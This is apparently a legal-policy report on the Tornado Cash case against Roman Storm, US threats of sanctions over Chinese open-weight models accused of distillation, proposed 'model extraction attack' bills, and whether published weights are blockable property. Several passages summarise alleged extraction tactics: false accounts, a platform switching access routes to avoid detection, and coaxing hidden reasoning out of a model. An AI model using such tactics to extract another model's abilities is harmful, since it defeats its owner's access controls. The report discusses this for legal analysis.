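| Count | Conspiracy to | Verdict | Maximum sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launder money | None | 20 years |
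| 2 | Operate an unlicensed money transmitting business | Guilty | 5 years |
| 3 | Violate IEEPA | None | 20 years |

In Count 3, prosecutors accused Storm of conspiring to deal in property of the Lazarus Group. OFAC had listed that group separately from Tornado Cash, so the count survived both the Fifth Circuit's ruling and the delisting.

The name of count 2 is misleading because one federal definition of an unlicensed money transmitting business covers any business that moves money its operators know to be criminal, whether or not it needed a licence. In May 2025 prosecutors dropped the allegation that Storm had failed to register the business and went to trial on the allegation about criminal money, which was the basis for the jury's conviction.

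The charges against Storm covered more than publishing code. According to Willkie, prosecutors alleged that he and Semenov had run a business and failed to add controls against money laundering although they knew criminals were using it. When the Justice Department announced the charges in 2023, it also accused the two men of paying for the infrastructure behind the service, promoting it and making millions of dollars in profit. Much of this conduct concerned the website, the relayers and the token, which people could still control after 2020.

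The allegation about missing controls is the hardest to assess. Screening wallets on the website would not have stopped a skilled thief, which weakens any claim that Storm could have kept the Lazarus Group out. That argument is a less complete defence to a conspiracy charge, because the crime is the agreement itself, and prosecutors need not show that a given safeguard would have stopped a particular theft.

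The Dutch judges convicted Pertsev of laundering, while the New York jurors could not agree on a laundering conspiracy charge against Storm on broadly similar facts. Jurors do not give reasons, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but the legal standards differ. The Dutch judges only had to find that Pertsev had accepted a significant risk, whereas US prosecutors had to convince all twelve jurors that Storm had knowingly joined a plan to launder money. Because a deadlock is not an acquittal, prosecutors may try the same counts again.

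### The acquittal motion and the retrial

Storm has asked the judge to acquit him on all three counts, and his motion is still pending in December 2026. To grant it, she would have to find that no reasonable jury could convict him on the evidence. His lawyers argue that prosecutors proved at most that he failed to stop criminals from using the mixer, not that he meant to help them. If the judge agrees, she could set aside the conviction on count 2 and prevent a second trial on counts 1 and 3. Otherwise the retrial, which the court has moved from an earlier date, is due to start on 26 April 2027.

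In October 2026 the two sides in Storm's case argued over how a ruling about another mixer, Bitcoin Fog, affects it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had upheld the conviction of Bitcoin Fog's operator, Roman Sterlingov. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the judges found that prosecutors had adequately tied his conduct to Washington, where they tried him, and that the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer was reliable enough.

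The finding about location may help the prosecution, because Storm lived in Washington State and stood trial in New York. The finding about forensic evidence matters less, because Sterlingov denied running Bitcoin Fog, while nobody doubts that Storm helped build Tornado Cash.

The two mixers also worked differently. Bitcoin Fog took customers' coins into its own wallets and later paid them out, so its operator clearly handled other people's money, while Storm never had custody of the deposits in the pools. The Washington court's ruling on a custodial mixer therefore can't settle whether someone is transmitting money by operating a website for a mixer that runs on its own, and a New York judge does not have to follow that ruling anyway.

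### What the Justice Department says about developers

While prosecuting Storm, the Justice Department announced that it would bring fewer such cases. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors in a memorandum to stop pursuing exchanges and mixers for what their users do. In August, two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the criminal division, said in a speech that writing code without ill intent is not a crime.

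Galeotti also made a more specific commitment about the kind of charge on which the jury had convicted Storm. He said the department would not approve new charges of that kind against a third party if the software was truly decentralised and only automated transactions between users, and the third party had no custody or control of users' money.

The pools alone would seem to fit this description. It is less clear that the whole project does, since its developers also ran a website and created a registry that collected fees. Venable had written a few months earlier, in *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, that the Fifth Circuit's decision preserved the difference between offering a service and creating a tool. Storm's case is difficult because he apparently did both, and a jury can't easily separate his responsibility for the service from his responsibility for the tool.

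Galeotti spoke only of new charges, and prosecutors have continued with the existing ones. His commitment is also only a policy and does not change what the statute prohibits. A later attorney general could charge a developer who relies on it today, if the time limit for prosecution has not run out.

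## 2026: the United States threatens sanctions over Chinese open-weight models

In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over another kind of published software, the AI models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download. He suspected the developers of building them by theft. The alleged method is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to huge numbers of questions. Distillation reproduces some of the stronger model's abilities without copying its weights, which the developer never sees.

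By early December 2026 the US government had apparently not sanctioned any Chinese developer for distillation. It had tightened controls on chips, sanctioned five Chinese entities over stolen Google documents, and accused one developer by name of distillation.

### From Kimi K3 to the November chip rule

The US developers OpenAI and Anthropic had complained for months that foreign competitors were harvesting answers from their models. In an April memo, the White House promised to work with the companies against the alleged theft, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

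On 16 July the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model called Kimi K3. Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that three independent rankings placed it first, second and third in the world respectively, though Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best proprietary models. US businesses were already adopting Chinese models because they were good enough and much cheaper, which threatened American AI companies' revenue.

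Axios reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering a ban on all open models from China, and officials quickly distanced themselves from the report. The next day Bessent told Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models but opposed theft. He said that if foreign developers were stealing from US companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". He also wrote on X that sanctions and the Entity List, a Commerce Department export blacklist, would be "on the table".

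On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He also said that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used more of these chips in Thailand. Existing export rules cover the chip accusation much more clearly than the distillation accusation.

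Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July. From then on, anyone could keep a working copy whatever the US government did to the company.

Nearly 200 US startups urged the government not to cut off Chinese open models, arguing that broad limits would make American companies less competitive, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said US companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones.

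Uren wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List. But according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the administration had not done so over distillation by 15 October. Zhou also cited comments by David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, suggesting that the companies' own technical defences could make government intervention less urgent.

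The Commerce Department did act in November, but it targeted chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced US computing power in overseas data centres by requiring licences, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Days later the department added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six related or similar firms to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the reason as a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users.

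### How strong is the distillation claim?

Bessent said officials were "finding watermarks" of US models on many Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). He presumably meant traces of the US models in the Chinese models' answers. Such traces are weak evidence of theft, because the web is full of text that US models wrote, and a model trained on that text can show the same traces.

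Kratsios was more specific. He said Moonshot used a "sophisticated internal platform" to switch between ways of reaching US models and avoid detection. The charge would be serious if he could prove it, because the evasion would have been deliberate. He made the charge in a post on X, and Moonshot did not answer reporters' requests for comment.

Later evidence came from the companies' defences. Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October and said they had cut by 90 to 99 percent the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. In November The Business Times reported that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter said safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is better evidence than the watermarks, since such safeguards wouldn't have delayed a developer that didn't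 rely on US models. But it rests on one anonymous source and concerns Z.ai, so it proves little about how Moonshot built K3.

Sceptics mostly accept that Chinese companies distil US models, but doubt that this explains how good their models are. Dean Ball, who heads a strategy team at OpenAI, wrote that he didn't think K3's performance could be "explained away by distillation". His view is more persuasive because OpenAI is one of the alleged victims. Fedasiuk gives examples of original Chinese work, including the change in training methods behind DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. Z.ai's experience is consistent with this, since its flagship was late but it still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November.

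The sceptics' argument weakens the economic case for sanctions more than the legal one. If Moonshot used false accounts to extract Fable's abilities, it could have broken the rules even if K3 gained only a little. The size of the gain would matter, however, under a law that requires a significant theft or a serious threat to the US economy.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 27 July that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and were a typical example of "AI hegemony". It threatened to take all necessary measures if the US substantially harmed Chinese interests. The ministry argued that Chinese models had come out at about the same time as leading US ones, implying that Chinese developers had no time to copy them. This is not a strong defence, because a developer can distil an earlier US model or add distilled answers late in training.

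The ministry's complaint of a double standard is stronger. It said many US companies had distilled Chinese models, and Fedasiuk calls distillation a standard method that every AI lab uses. But Kratsios had called legitimate distillation fair and objected only to covert extraction. An American company that wants to learn from an open Chinese model can download it, so it doesn't need false accounts.

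### What each measure would forbid

Bessent mentioned sanctions and the Entity List together, but they restrict dealings in different directions. In 2025 the administration had also discussed an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. It also weighed supply-chain restrictions, and members of Congress have since proposed bans on government use of the models.

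| Measure | What it would forbid | Effect on a copy that a US company already has |
|---|---|---|
| SDN listing | US persons' dealings with the developer and with its property | Depends on whether the copy is property in which the developer has an interest |
| Entity List | Sending the developer controlled US goods, software or technology without a licence | None |
| Liability order for hosts | Hosting a Chinese model without a security guarantee and acceptance of liability | The host could keep offering it only on those terms |
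| Supply-chain rule | Whatever dealings in the developer's technology the Commerce Department chose to prohibit | Could range from none to a ban on building it into products |
| Procurement ban | Use or purchase by federal agencies | None for private use, but the company could lose government customers |

If OFAC put Moonshot on the SDN list, a US company that paid Moonshot to run K3 for it would have to stop. Banks would freeze Moonshot's accounts, and Americans could not buy its shares. It is much less clear whether a company that had downloaded K3 could keep running it on its own computers. The company would owe Moonshot nothing for each use, and OFAC would have to show that Moonshot still had an interest in that copy, perhaps through the licence.

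The Entity List restricts exports to a listed company but does not itself ban anyone from using the company's models. An American who downloads a Chinese model is at most importing something. Under the Megaspeed listing, for example, suppliers need a licence for every item that US export rules cover, and officials refuse it by default. A listed model developer would mainly lose access to chips and other technology for building its next model.

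The Commerce Department added Z.ai to the Entity List in January 2025 over its alleged role in China's military modernisation. In July 2026 the US company Hugging Face nonetheless used Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in. It had first tried leading US models, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack commands. Running GLM 5.2 on its own hardware also let Hugging Face keep its sensitive data in-house.

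Axios described an Entity List action as "effectively cutting off U.S. access without a license". That misstates what the list forbids, but it could accurately describe how cautious companies would respond. In 2022, GitHub and others went further than OFAC's order required, and a US cloud company might likewise drop a listed developer's models to avoid trouble.

Supply-chain rules could directly restrict the use of Chinese models. These rules rest on a 2019 executive order, issued under IEEPA, that lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions involving technology from companies that a foreign adversary controls. In 2024 the department used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States or updating it there. A similar rule for AI could bar US companies from hosting a Chinese model or selling products that contain it. The government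 would not need to prove that the developer had distilled anything, because such rules are usually based on the security risk to American users.

The proposals on government use also restrict models based on where they come from. The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using models by "foreign entities of concern" and software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon prohibit models from ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai, as well as models that others had substantially derived from them, for example by further training or distillation. An American startup that fine-tuned K3 could therefore lose military customers even if it had stolen nothing.

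None of these measures would make it illegal to publish weights. The White House's AI framework, which asks companies to submit closed models for voluntary review, states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Commercial motives may still matter. According to Uren, an unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that leading US labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every few months. Free, capable models hurt those labs no matter how developers trained them, so the labs would have reason to welcome a case based on theft.

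### The trade-secret law and the Google engineer

The government already has a sanctions law for stolen technology, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect in January 2023. It requires sanctions on certain foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). On 19 October 2026, the State Department used it in an AI case against five Chinese entities linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer.

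Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential Google files, including designs of its AI chips, to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The judge later threw out the espionage verdicts because there was too little evidence that Ding had acted for the Chinese government, and in September sentenced him to a year in prison, according to *USA* (2026), a report in the Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that Ding is appealing.

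One of the five entities is Zhisuan, which Ding founded in 2023 while still at Google. The others are MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, and three partnerships connected with it. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a stake, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). Sanctions under the law can therefore apply to a thief's investors as well as to the company that hopes to use the secrets.

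OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) placed the five on the Non-SDN Menu-Based Sanctions List. Despite the name, the sanctions fully block their property and ban all transactions "except for the importation of goods". They also restrict loans, currency dealings, bank transfers and investment. OFAC gave companies until 19 January 2027 to wind down certain existing business, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026). Beijing strongly objected, as it had to the threats in July.

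Ding's case is a useful precedent for sanctioning an AI company, but a poor one for distillation. Ding took internal documents that Google had kept secret, whereas a developer that distils a model collects answers that the model's owner supplies to customers. The owner can hardly claim that those answers are secret. The Polish report also notes that the legal status of distillation is less clear than that of ordinary trade-secret theft.

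The government would have a better case over the parts of a model's reasoning that its owner tries to hide. Anthropic designed its October safeguards largely to stop outsiders from extracting such reasoning. If Moonshot had tricked a model into revealing it, prosecutors or sanctions officials could argue that Moonshot had obtained something Anthropic was keeping secret.

The same problem arises under Executive Order 13694, the hacking order that OFAC used against Tornado Cash. The order also covers foreign companies that profit from trade secrets they know someone stole by cyber means. Fedasiuk believes Washington already has the legal powers it needs and should use them against industrial-scale fraud, not ordinary distillation. His distinction is sensible, but fraud against a company's sign-up system doesn't automatically make the model's answers trade secrets.

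### Two bills that define the offence

Two proposals in Congress would avoid that difficulty by creating a new ground for sanctions, the "model extraction attack". The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act (S. 5252), has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors in the Senate. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in June as an amendment to a larger House bill.

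Both define an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop, train or improve another model. The model's owner must be American. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

- it gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic limits;
- it uses false or unauthorised credentials;
- it breaks terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

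The third condition gives private companies considerable influence over who could face sanctions. If OpenAI changed its terms to permit some kinds of training, those kinds would no longer count as attacks. The definition also has no minimum size, despite "large-scale" in the Senate bill's title. A Chinese graduate student who trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers could technically meet it. The number of queries matters only as evidence of purpose, as do signs such as coordinated accounts or a burst of activity while a rival model is in development.

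Under both bills, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to determine which foreign parties had carried out attacks or supplied the fraudulent accounts used in them. Most of the attention is on China and Russia, but the bills would cover a company from any foreign country that conducted an attack. They would not cover American companies that did the same thing.

The bills differ on whether penalties are mandatory. Under the BLADE Act, the Commerce Department "shall" add every offending entity to the Entity List, and the President "shall" block its property under IEEPA. The President could waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest. Under Huizenga's version, the President "may" block property, and an interagency committee would decide by majority vote whether to add an entity to the Entity List.

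Huizenga's version is also more lenient about past attacks. The committee would vote only on attacks that officials identified after their first assessment, whereas the Senate bill would require listings based on the first assessment too. If Commerce concluded in that assessment that Moonshot had attacked Fable to build K3, the BLADE Act would put Moonshot on the Entity List unless the President waived the listing. Under the House text, the President could block Moonshot's property, but the committee would vote only if Moonshot attacked again.

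Both bills have exceptions for humanitarian aid and for US intelligence and law enforcement work. They have no exception for information or open models and, unlike the 2022 trade-secret law, none for imports of goods. Because the blocking would take place under IEEPA, that statute's exemption for publications would presumably still apply.

The bills make no distinction between a developer that publishes its weights and one that keeps them on its own servers. Either would face the same penalties for distilling Fable through false accounts, while a developer that published an equally good model without distilling anything would face none. Neither bill forbids Americans to download, host or run the resulting model. The blocking power would use the usual wording and cover the developer's "property and interests in property", so its effect on copies of K3 would again depend on what counts as property.

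## Whether published model weights are property that can be blocked

Putting Moonshot on the SDN list would let OFAC block an American company's downloaded copy of Kimi K3 only if the copy is property and Moonshot still has an interest in it. No court has applied these conditions to model weights, so any answer is an inference from the Fifth Circuit's opinion, OFAC's regulations and the developers' licences.

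### Can anyone own a set of weights?

The Fifth Circuit's test is whether anyone can own the thing, and one dictionary that Willett cited describes ownership as the right to "possess, use, and dispose of something". Moonshot published K3 as 96 files that together hold 2.8 trillion numbers, according to Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek*. Applying the test to K3 requires first deciding whether the thing is one company's copy of those files or the sequence of numbers that all the copies share.

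| | A Tornado Cash pool | A US company's copy of K3 | The numbers that all copies share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone own it? | No | Almost certainly, the company | Only if the law gives someone rights in them |
| Can anyone exclude others? | No | Yes, from that copy | Only through the courts, and only with such rights |
| Can anyone change or delete it? | No | Yes, the company | No, because too many people have copies |
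| Can anyone earn from it? | Its creators cannot | Yes, by using it or charging for access | Yes, if someone has rights to license |

The company's own copy of the weights easily qualifies as property, because the company can lock, sell or wipe the server that holds it, or alter the weights by further training. A judge might hesitate to call a file property separately from the disk that holds it. But the company has at least as much power over its file as developers have over a mutable smart contract, and Judge Willett thought people could own such contracts in at least one sense.

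The main difference from Tornado Cash is the number of copies. Each Tornado Cash pool is a single shared program that nobody controls, while whoever holds a copy of K3 controls that copy. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, which argues against a hasty ban, points out that neither Moonshot nor a government can recall the copies. But an American company could obey an order to stop running K3, whereas nobody could have obeyed an order to shut down a pool.

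If the copy counted as blocked property, the company would have to stop using it and report it to OFAC. It probably could not delete the file without permission, because blocking preserves property and the rules forbid any dealing in it. This would be an odd result, because thousands of other people could still copy the same file for free.

The copy passes the test, but as the American company's property, which does little to help OFAC. Treasury lost in the Fifth Circuit because it could not show that the pools were property at all. With weights, the harder task would probably be showing that the foreign developer still had an interest in a copy that someone else controlled.

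### What the developer keeps after a release

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 578.309* (2022) still defined an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever" in February 2026. OFAC's list of property includes royalties and interests that are "present, future, or contingent". The Fifth Circuit did not decide whether Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools, so no appeals court has decided how broadly the definition applies to published software.

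If OFAC lists a foreign carmaker, an American who bought one of its cars years ago can keep driving it, even though the carmaker still owns the design and the trademark, but must stop any instalment payments still owed to the carmaker. Someone who downloads model weights is in a less certain position, because the developer normally licenses the copy instead of selling it, and the rights the developer keeps in that copy depend largely on the licence.

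Most of the prominent open-weight models have permissive licences, which let people do nearly anything with the files. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), 61.4 percent of the top 500 models had such a licence, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT. Lawfare reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* reproduces the MIT wording from an earlier Moonshot licence. That wording lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, sublicense and sell the software free of charge, provided they keep the copyright notice.

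A developer that releases weights under the MIT licence is never paid by downloaders and cannot choose who they are. It keeps the copyright, if weights can be copyrighted, and the right to require that copies include the licence notice. The Apache licence leaves the developer slightly more, because the licence it grants to the developer's patents ends if the user brings a patent suit over the software. OFAC could argue that these are interests of "any nature". It could also argue that each run of a program uses the developer's copyright, because the computer copies the program into memory to run it.

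That argument is reasonable but probably too weak to justify blocking the copy. The developer has already given permission for every later use and gains nothing from any particular one. An old licence would not excuse a forbidden transaction, because OFAC's rules apply despite contracts signed before a listing, but a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is not transacting with the developer.

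Moonshot AI kept more rights when it released K3. *Kimi-K3*, the model's page on the download site Hugging Face, carries a licence with a 2026 copyright notice and a free grant nearly as broad as MIT's. However, a company that sells access to models, which the licence calls "Model as a Service", needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million from any source over any 12 months. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither requirement applies to purely internal use.

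The requirement for an agreement was new. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had added only the display rule to the MIT text (Willison, 2026). Interconnected, a technology blog, called the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The blog said Moonshot would probably get a share of the revenue, and that the legal effect of this revenue would be "regulability".

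This is persuasive for the large hosts. A host that has signed an agreement with Moonshot probably owes it money, and OFAC clearly counts both the contract and the debt as property. For a company that uses K3 only internally, the licence differs little from the MIT licence, and Moonshot's interest in the company's copy is about as weak as it would be under MIT terms.

Small hosts fall between the two. A startup that sells access to K3 and earns $5 million a year owes Moonshot nothing today, but it will need an agreement if its revenue passes $20 million. Because OFAC's definition of property covers contingent interests, OFAC could argue that Moonshot already has one in the startup's copy. A court might accept this, although Moonshot would gain only the chance to negotiate.

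A developer could also give up any copyright in the weights and release them without conditions. Nobody could then exclude anyone from using the weights, and in that respect they would resemble the pools. Each copy would still belong to its holder, but the developer would have no legal claim on it. OFAC could then point only to the benefit that a popular free model brings to its maker. For example, Interconnected reported that Moonshot switched to open weights because its first model, which was closed, drew so little response, and that the resulting attention brought in business and investors.

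The Florida court accepted a similar argument about TORN, but an appeals court later vacated the decision. The theory is even weaker for weights, because a model's reputation doesn't depend on any one person's copy. A developer that expects sanctions might therefore protect its American users by giving up its rights in advance, as the Tornado Cash developers protected the pools by giving up control.

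Moonshot would have to give up its US copyright in K3 before OFAC put the company on its sanctions list. OFAC's rules treat surrendering or releasing a right in property as a transfer, and a transfer of blocked property after a listing is void unless OFAC permits it. If Moonshot announced after its listing that it had given up the copyright, the announcement would probably have no effect under US law.

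### The dispute over copyright in weights

Copyright is the most likely source of a lasting interest in copies of the weights that other people hold. Willett accepted that people can own copyrights, so a copyright in K3 would clearly be property that OFAC could block. Other kinds of intellectual property fit published weights poorly. Publication ends any claim to secrecy, and *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes weights as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions".

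Henderson and Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), argue that copyright probably does not protect model weights, for two reasons. First, US law requires a human author, and the Copyright Office said in 2023 that it would not register works a machine produces without creative input from a person. That policy concerned the output of AI models, but an automated process creates the weights too. Second, even if a court found a human author, the weights are probably functional, and copyright does not protect functional things. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that a developer could claim the weights as a database of its training data.

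The best reply is that people make many choices before training begins. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether selecting the data, algorithms and settings makes someone the author of the result. A photographer also uses a machine and gets a copyright, but usually has a fair idea of the picture that will result, whereas nobody at Moonshot chose any of the 2.8 trillion numbers or could have predicted them. Henderson and Lemley seem to have the better argument under current US law, though there is no settled precedent.

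Developers' own behaviour does little to settle whether model weights are property. In March 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up once copies had spread and people had begun to contest the requests. Meta evidently thought it had a copyright worth asserting, but it may have stopped because the effort was futile, and no judge ruled on the claim.

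If copyright protects weights, a developer that releases them under a free licence still has rights it can enforce. A federal appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) that a programmer who gives away open-source code can sue for copyright infringement when someone ignores the licence's conditions. OFAC could cite that case to show that Moonshot kept an enforceable right in every copy of K3.

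If weights have no copyright, Moonshot must rely on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to its terms. Henderson and Lemley argue that developers and users often never form a valid contract. Someone who got K3 from a third party without accepting any terms would then hold a copy in which Moonshot had no obvious interest. An agreement would still bind a host that signed it.

Moonshot's licence covers the software in the release as well as the weights, and courts do recognise copyright in source code. But users can often do without the developer's code. Henderson and Lemley note that the software that runs a model is usually simple to rewrite, and Moonshot lists several independent programs that can run K3. A cautious company could use one of these and delete Moonshot's code.

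To block ordinary copies of K3, Treasury's lawyers would probably have to argue that Moonshot, the Chinese company Treasury accuses of theft, has a valid US copyright in the resulting model. If that argument succeeded, Moonshot would have a stronger legal claim against American companies that ignored its licence, at least once the sanctions ended.

### Listing Moonshot for what it did

OFAC could list Moonshot without deciding whether model weights are property, because a designation depends on what the developer did. In February 2026, it listed Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian broker of hacking tools, along with his company, Operation Zero, and several associates. According to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026), they had resold cyber tools that were stolen American trade secrets. OFAC acted under Executive Order 13694, the hacking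 order. It could block the network's money and contracts whether or not anyone owned the copies of the tools already circulating.

OFAC's regulations under that order define misappropriation to include obtaining something "under false pretenses". That definition would fit an accusation that Moonshot used false accounts to reach Anthropic's Fable model. But the order covers the misappropriation of only certain things, including trade secrets and "funds or economic resources". OFAC could try to avoid the trade-secret problem by calling a model's abilities an economic resource, but this reading is untested and a court might find it strained.

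OFAC would also need evidence, and the timing makes it harder to show that Moonshot distilled Fable. Fable became public on 1 July 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, which left very little time to collect Fable's answers and train on them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot denies distilling other models, and quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that Fable "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher". OFAC could also give distillation of earlier American models as grounds, which the timing does much less to rule out.

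If Moonshot were on the list, Americans could not pay it, accept services from it or provide services to it. They also could not negotiate with it or sign a contract that it had signed. The same rules would apply to any company at least half owned by Moonshot and other listed parties together.

Working with listed parties would become risky too. The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) advises programmers that they may generally review and use an unsolicited correction from a listed company's employee. But if they discuss with that employee how to improve it, they may be providing a service. A project that requires contributors to sign an intellectual property agreement cannot accept one from a listed party. The foundation concedes that OFAC has issued no clear guidance on open source, so its advice is probably cautious.

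In October 2024, the maintainers of the Linux operating system removed eleven Russian developers from the official list of people responsible for parts of its code, according to inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)*, but anyone could still download Linux. Similarly, if OFAC listed Moonshot, an American engineer who found a bug in K3's code could probably publish a fix for everyone, but should not work on it with Moonshot's staff.

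Officials have also floated a broader measure, declaring a new national emergency under IEEPA to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models, according to Just Security. The government would not have to prove that any developer had distilled anything. But IEEPA would still require each transaction to involve property in which a foreign party had an interest.

### If OFAC listed Moonshot

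The table assumes that OFAC puts Moonshot on the SDN list in January 2027 and issues no licences. Its answers are inferences, since neither OFAC nor a court has ruled on such a case. They also do not account for the informational-materials exemption, which could make several of the activities lawful even if Moonshot has an interest in the weights.

| Who | Likely answer | Reason | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
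| A person who already has a copy and uses it privately | Can keep using it | Owes Moonshot nothing and needs nothing from it | Moderate |
| A new downloader | Can probably take a copy that a third party has posted, but should avoid Moonshot's own page | A download from Moonshot could count as receiving goods or services from a listed party | High |
| A US model hub | Must close Moonshot's account, but can probably keep copies that other users post | Hosting the account is a service to Moonshot, while hosting another user's copy is a service to that user | Low for the account, moderate for the copies |
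| A cloud host above the $20 million threshold | Must stop if it has an agreement, and cannot sign one if it has not | The agreement is a contract with a listed party | Low with an agreement, high without one |
| A firm selling a fine-tuned version | Can probably continue if the licence does not require an agreement | Moonshot receives no payment, but may have rights in the altered weights | High |
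| A customer of Moonshot's own API, its paid online service | Must stop | The customer pays a listed party for a service | Very low |

A new downloader is in a weaker position than an existing user because Moonshot would be licensing K3 to someone new after its listing, and OFAC could regard that as a void transfer of rights. The downloader's best answer is that K3's licence lets every holder sublicense it, so an American who downloaded K3 in 2026 can pass on the permission without involving Moonshot. OFAC might reply that the permission still comes from Moonshot's copyright, and a court would then have to decide whether Moonshot has a copyright in the weights.

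The closest official precedent for the hub is FAQ 1076, in which OFAC let Americans copy and post the Tornado Cash code. OFAC's condition, as quoted by EFF, was that they do so "in a way that does not involve a prohibited transaction". Copies of K3 that other people had posted would probably meet that condition. OFAC could remove most of the doubt by publishing similar guidance on the day of the listing. If it waited five weeks, as it did in 2022, a hub might well delete every version of K3, including those posted by users with no connection to Moonshot.

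OFAC could also try to apply the distinction it made in 2022 and let people copy K3 but not run it. The comparison with the mixer would be poor, because people who used the mixer sent money through a program that OFAC had blocked, whereas someone who runs K3 on their own computer sends nothing to Moonshot and uses no program that Moonshot operates.

A large cloud host without an agreement would break the licence if it offered K3, but signing an agreement would break the sanctions. It could avoid this only by arguing that copyright doesn't cover weights and that the licence never bound it. That argument might well succeed, but few cloud companies would risk strict liability on an unsettled point of copyright law when they could offer another model instead.

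Fine-tuning raises the hardest questions. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, asked in July 2026 how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative that someone later hosted in Europe. Moonshot's licence extends to "derivative works", so if copyright protects K3, Moonshot probably has an interest in a lightly altered version. No rule says how much a startup must change the model before that interest ends. A startup that distilled K3 into a new model would have a better case that Moonshot has no interest in it, because the new model would contain none of K3's weights.

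The licence's display rule would require a firm with more than 100 million users to show the name "Kimi K3". This could create a small sanctions risk, because OFAC lists public relations among the services that Americans may not provide to a listed party. Treating a label as public relations would be a stretch, but a careful lawyer would probably tell the firm to ask OFAC first.

A European company hosting the derivative is not a US person, so most of these rules would not bind it directly, but they would still bind its American customers. If the host shared its revenue with Moonshot, part of each customer's payment would reach a listed party, and OFAC could treat the payment as an indirect benefit to Moonshot. Just Security warns that customers may never see the terms of a host's agreement, so they might be unable to check whether the host shares revenue.

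### Weights that Americans publish

Suppose an American company trains a model with its own staff and publishes the weights under the Apache licence. If no foreign country or national has an interest in the weights, the President cannot use IEEPA's blocking power against them. Foreign hackers' use of the model would not change this, because each hacker would have an interest in their own copy, but not in anyone else's or in the company's rights. OFAC could list the hackers and forbid Americans to help them, but the weights would stay online.

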